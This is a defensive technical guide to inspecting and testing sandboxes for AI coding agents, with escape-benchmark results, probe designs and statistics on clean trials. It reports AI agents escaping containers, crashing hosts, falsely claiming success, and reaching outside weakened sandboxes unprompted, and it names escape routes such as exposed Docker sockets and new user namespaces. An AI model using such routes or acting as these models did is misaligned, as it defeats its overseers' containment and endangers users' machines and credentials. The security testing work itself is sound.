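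A clean report from a tool that inspects Docker or Kubernetes leaves much of an agent's sandbox unexamined. Such tools don't evaluate the arguments that an agent passes to bubblewrap, and they can't detect whether an approved domain accepts uploads or whether an editor will run a file from the workspace.

Container security checklists can conflict even when they cover the same settings. ivision's *Most important container security setting* compares Docker's and LXC's advice on whether programs in the container run as root and whether the container has its own user namespace. Of the four combinations, three satisfy Docker's guidance and only two satisfy LXC's. The two evidently differ on a container that runs as an ordinary user but shares the host's user namespace. LXC's guidance is better for hostile code, because root in such a container is also root on the host.

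NCC Group's *NSA CISA Kubernetes Security Guidance a Critical Review* found the two US agencies' advice mostly sensible, but with omissions and some points that were already out of date when the guidance was published.

Specialists can also overlook problems in the layer next to the one they are examining. While building their container-escape tests, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes. Two used default SSH credentials in the virtual machine around the container, and another used a flaw in eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, on a machine they had set up to test something else. They turned off password logins, replaced the default keys and removed the unneeded kernel features. A container checklist would probably have missed the SSH credentials, because the login service was part of the virtual machine.

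The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance is to replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre advises organisations to model threats to an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services, and not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or agent framework. Riskier deployments should use robust sandboxes and deny network connections by default where possible. The centre also recommends separating the agent's execution from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. It warns that agents may themselves find weaknesses in these controls.

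Older British guidance was more specific about how strong the isolation should be. *Cloud security guidance separation*, a government document since withdrawn, described a hypervisor as the typical way to separate customers' computing, with separate physical hardware as an occasional alternative. The payment industry's advice similarly recommends hypervisor-level isolation or a dedicated sandbox such as gVisor for high-risk workloads. Neither an ordinary container nor bubblewrap would meet either description. That is a reasonable standard for code from strangers, although Dinaburg's results mean that a hypervisor alone is no longer enough.

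Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guide recommends rehearsing emergency shutdown and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It excludes production systems, so a company can't treat it as a checklist for agents in daily use. But it gives inspectors useful questions for any configuration: can somebody stop the agent and cut its network connection at once, and when did they last try?

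### The running example inspected

Suppose a defender inspects the test run under bubblewrap on the developer's laptop, which has Docker installed. The configuration is the one from the first section.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap found | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: credentials stay hidden | Empty folders cover the SSH and cloud folders | A package registry's token sits in another file in the home folder | Hide the whole home folder and mount back only what the tests need |
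| Reading: credentials stay hidden | Environment of the test process | It contains a copy of a cloud token | Start from an empty environment and pass on named variables only |
| Reading: no access to host programs' memory | Namespace identifiers | The test run shares the host's inter-process communication namespace | Add the missing bubblewrap argument |
| Writing: only the workspace and temporary folder | Mount list and open handles | None | None |
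| Running: no route to more kernel code | Capability sets are empty, but the limit on new user namespaces is in the thousands | The tests can create a namespace and gain capabilities there | Forbid further user namespaces |
| Running: no code on the host | Search for socket files | Docker's control socket is visible and the developer's account may use it | Hide the folder that holds the socket |
| Running: no code on the host | Log of programs that open workspace files | The editor's Git integration and interpreter search act on files the tests can change | Give the agent a separate clone and import reviewed commits |
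| Communicating: approved parties only | Proxy's domain list | A wildcard covers a code-hosting site that accepts uploads | Install packages first, then close the network |
| All four | Running and installed kernel versions | The laptop has not restarted since the last kernel update | Restart |

The most damaging flaws should be fixed first. The Docker socket comes first, because access to it would make the other fixes pointless, and hiding it takes one argument. The tokens come next, because the tests can read one and use the proxy's wildcard to upload it to an attacker's account without breaking any limit. Revoking both tokens is also wise if unfamiliar code has already run under this configuration. Instead of environment variables, NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets so that the agent never holds them, which a proxy on the host can do.

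Some corrections will break the tests. Compilers and package managers often keep files in the home folder, so the developer will have to add several paths back, each of which needs a check for credentials. If the relay's socket is in the same folder as Docker's, hiding that folder also cuts the tests off from the proxy. The defender should take a second reading after the changes, while the tests are passing, because the fixes that make them pass again may have reopened a gap.

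The "none" in the writing row means only that the recorded limits match the claim. A kernel flaw could still let a process write elsewhere. The defender needs live tests to learn whether the limits hold when a program tries to get past them.

A script on the host can do much of this inspection by comparing each new sandbox with the approved record. It can stop the tests if a namespace identifier matches the host's, an unexpected mount is writable or a new socket appears. The script and the approved record must be stored where the agent cannot write to them. A person should repeat the full inspection after a change to the agent, the kernel or the proxy's list. They should also repeat it whenever the developer installs an editor extension, since the extension may read files in the workspace without changing anything in the sandbox.

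## Testing a configuration with probes and AI agents

After an inspection, a defender can test the sandbox live in two ways. A probe attempts one act that the sandbox should block. In an open-ended attempt, a person or an AI agent looks for any way to reach an assigned goal outside the sandbox.

### Probes with a known right answer

These probes suit the running example once the defender has made the corrections from the inspection.

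| Claim | Act attempted from inside the test run | What the tester checks on the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open a decoy file in the hidden SSH folder | The decoy's random text appears in no output or workspace file |
| Writing | Create a file in the home folder | The host's home folder has no new file |
| Running | Create another user namespace | The host lists no new namespace |
| Running | Connect to Docker's control socket | Docker's service received no request |
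| Communicating | Contact a listener on the tester's second machine, directly and through the proxy | The listener recorded nothing |
| Communicating | Look up a unique name under a domain the tester owns | The domain's name server received no query |

The outside check matters because a program's own report can be misleading. Under bubblewrap, a write to the home folder may succeed in a private in-memory folder and leave the host untouched. A network probe may fail only because the listener was off, so the tester should also run each probe once without the sandbox, where it should succeed.

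Red Hat's (2026) comparison of three containers included good controls. Each attack succeeded in at least one container, which proved that the attack worked. The tester also cleared the host's page cache between runs, so one result could not carry over into the next.

Simple probes can find serious faults. A single request to any site, made with an empty list of allowed domains, would have exposed the flaw that left Claude Code's network open for five weeks. The tester should also make bubblewrap unavailable and check that the agent then refuses to run commands.

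*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one existing collection of probes, SandboxEval, which tests a system that runs untrusted model-written code for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. But a probe covers only an act that somebody thought of, so a tester who had never heard of Cursor's search for Python interpreters would not have written a probe for it.

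### Why an open-ended attempt needs a second sandbox

An open-ended attempt can find routes that nobody listed, but if it succeeds on a developer's laptop, the tester has caused a real escape. The agent may also crash the machine or keep going after it gets out. Testers therefore put the sandbox under test inside another one:

1. The tester creates a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials or private code.
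2. The tester puts a marker file with random text in the virtual machine and builds the sandbox under test beside it.
3. The agent gets a shell in the inner sandbox and the task of bringing back the text.
4. The tester compares the agent's answer with the marker, then deletes the virtual machine.

The marker proves access without exposing anything of value. Its text must be random because some models falsely claim success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of the failed attempts that Marchand and colleagues checked for false claims, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt.

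Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* has the agent write a marker instead. It contains 15 challenges and can also test a user's own container. After the agent's attempt, a separate container checks that the right text is in the right file. The file is in the temporary directory of whichever machine runs Docker, so that machine should be disposable too. SandboxBench does not count reading host files as an escape. This is too lenient for the running example, where a thief only needs to read the SSH key, so a tester should use one marker for reading and another for writing.

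Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to have the model under test examine the sandbox first. The model reviews the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, the network is off, and the test ideally takes place inside a second sandbox. If the sandbox being tested is a virtual machine, a spare computer with nothing else on it is a safer outer layer than another virtual machine, which would require nested virtualisation, the feature behind Januscape.

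### SandboxEscapeBench

The most detailed public measurements come from SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container tests that Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers planted a known weakness in each test. Four tests involve Kubernetes, which manages container clusters. Eight involve the container's settings or the software that starts it, and six involve the kernel or its separation of processes.

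The agent has a shell in the container, usually as root, and internet access. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present. It succeeds only if it returns the exact text of a marker file in the virtual machine that surrounds the container. Each model made five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Four newer models later had a limit of 100 million.

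An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete it. A level 1 task would take under ten minutes, and a level 5 task one or two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed. The table gives the share of counted attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
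| GPT-5-nano | 2.5 million | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 million | 80% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.5 million | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
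| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

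The ratings predict difficulty for people better than for models. The strongest models did much better at level 5 than at level 4, though level 4 has only two tasks. According to the text accompanying the original results, no model succeeded at levels 4 and 5, but in the full results Opus 4.5 solved one level-5 task in two of five attempts.

Marchand and colleagues also give Opus 4.5 two overall scores, 49% and 56%. The 49% is the share of planned attempts that succeeded, 44 of 90. The table shows 52% because it divides the same 44 successes by 84, leaving out six attempts, probably ones that technical errors interrupted. They present the 56% as a share of attempts, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 of 18. The fair comparisons with Mythos Preview are therefore 49% against 84% of attempts, and 56% against 100% of tasks solved at least once. Even these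 overstate the difference between the models, because Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed escape attempts, the sandbox stopped responding after the model damaged it. The same happened in 20 of 31 failures for Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5. Some of these crashes took down only the container, and others took down the virtual machine around it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's session. That is reasonable for measuring a model, but a defender testing a configuration should record a host crash as a sandbox failure, because few policies are meant to allow a test run to stop the developer's machine.

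### What the benchmark leaves out

Every task contains a planted weakness, so the scores describe the models, not the safety of a well-configured container. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout in the first round used an already disclosed flaw. The newest numbered flaw among the tasks dates from 2024, and a model may partly remember published attacks on such flaws. The benchmark does not measure whether a model can find an unknown flaw, though Dinaburg's test showed that this is possible.

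Marchand and colleagues also left out side channels, hypervisor escapes, and attempts to persuade a person to help. Nobody monitored the agents, so they had no need to hide. Monitoring would make a real escape harder, but a real attacker would also have the routes that the benchmark leaves out.

### Tests of hardened configurations

Two later tests included configurations without a known weakness. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security vendor Escape, describes 63 runs by four Claude models in eleven containers. Nine containers had a deliberate mistake and two were hardened, one running under gVisor. Each run had a budget of $2.

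Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight weak containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from five, each time on the first try and for under 30 cents. No model escaped from either hardened container. The prompt was the same every time, so the difference between the weak and hardened containers is good evidence that correct settings stop an attacker of this strength. But the stronger models' attacks were short, since they stopped after trying only seven to 22 things on a container they could not escape.

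Edera, which published the *Container Escape Benchmark*, sells containers isolated by small virtual machines. It repeated the 18 scenarios on its own product and reported 16 blocked, one mitigated and one exposed. It tested 14 on a live cluster and judged the other four from the product's design, because they needed software or kernel versions that the product does not use. The exposed scenario mounted a host folder into the container.

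Edera then gave Opus 4.6 root access and Edera's architecture documents, and asked it to escape without such a mount. The model tried for days and found no way out. This is a harder test than replaying old Linux flaws, most of which could not have worked against a different design. However, the result comes from one attempt by one model, and Edera, which sells the product, set up the test.

The benchmark paper's advice about ordinary containers has become stricter. Edera quotes it as calling correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes appropriate "for current models", but the updated paper recommends treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

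### When the model does not try

An agent may fail to escape because of the model's behaviour and not the sandbox's strength. GPT-5.2 scored well below the older GPT-5. It gave up before using up its token budget in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained some kind of refusal.

Inspect Evals warns that a result of "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent never properly attempted it. In one SandboxBench challenge, the container had permission to load code into the host's kernel, which is plainly dangerous. All three models with published results failed because the files needed to build that code were missing, so a tester who saw only the result might have approved the container.

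Another kind of test checks whether a model leaves a weak sandbox when nobody asks it to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help. Siren has 26 such sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a hardened outer sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Recent Claude models reached or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They then used what they found without good reason in 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5.

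A system prompt that described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96%. Such a prompt is worth adding in daily use, although it has no effect on a malicious package. A tester should leave it out of an escape test, because a model that obeys it won't test the sandbox.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance p of escaping, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

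(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five clean trials, 0.05^(1/5) is about 0.55, so the true escape rate could still be as high as 45%.

| Clean trials | Highest escape rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Marchand and colleagues report 43% for zero successes in five attempts because they use a different method, the Wilson interval, but the practical meaning is the same. The run counts in Escape's test suggest six attempts on each hardened container, which would put the bound for each at 39%. Edera's single long attempt belongs in the first row.

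Even a 1% escape rate would give about a 95% chance of at least one escape over 300 hostile sessions. Many attempts in SandboxEscapeBench cost around $1, so 300 would cost about $300. If each attempt used 100 million tokens and the cost rose in proportion, the total would be about $12,000.

### Why the bound can fail

The bound applies only to the model and setup that the tester used. Opus 4.5 failed all five attempts at one task involving control groups, which gives an upper bound of 45% on its success rate. That calculation was correct, but Mythos Preview, a stronger attacker with a larger budget, succeeded in all five of its attempts.

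The same model succeeds more often with a larger token budget. Across the benchmark, the success rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in budget added a similar amount. On some individual tasks, successful attempts all needed about the same number of tokens, so 300 attempts that stop short of that number can all fail where one longer attempt would succeed.

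Trials are also rarely independent. If one prompt leads the model to ignore a particular socket, it may ignore that socket every time. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with an effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two trials. With 300 trials and a modest correlation of 0.1, n_eff is about 10, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 27%. The correction is only a rough guide here, since a tester who has seen no escapes cannot measure ρ.

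A tester can reduce the overlap by varying the model, the prompt and the information the agent receives. When Marchand and colleagues told the agents which weakness to look for, Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, while GPT-5's success rate hardly changed. Giving some agents the full configuration is therefore an easy way to test the sandbox more rigorously, but the tester should also run some agents without it.

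### When to test again

A clean result describes one combination of software, settings and attacker, so a change to any of them can make it obsolete.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, hypervisor or container software | The new version may contain new flaws or enforce a rule differently | All probes, and open-ended attempts after a major update |
| Profile, mounts or domain list | One new exception can undo another rule | All probes |
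| Tool set, including tool servers and editor extensions | A new host program may act on the sandbox's files | New probes for that program, and open-ended attempts with it running |
| Model or token budget | The measured escape rate came from a weaker attacker | Open-ended attempts |

Probes are quick enough to run automatically at the start of each session. Open-ended attempts take longer, but Anthropic recommends spending a long time on them before an evaluation, which can involve thousands of runs.

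A test result can also become outdated when nothing on the machine has changed. This year Tencent, with the help of an AI system, found a flaw in vhost, a part of the kernel that handles devices for virtual machines. Help Net Security reports that the flaw had been there for about nine years and, in one setup, let a guest write into the host's QEMU process. An affected host could have passed its tests during those years and still had the flaw. After such a disclosure, the tester should first check whether the running kernel has the fix, which is faster and more certain than asking an agent to exploit the flaw.

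The tester should use the strongest model available for open-ended attempts, even if the team's own agent runs on a cheaper one, because a malicious package in the repository may carry an attack that a stronger model wrote.
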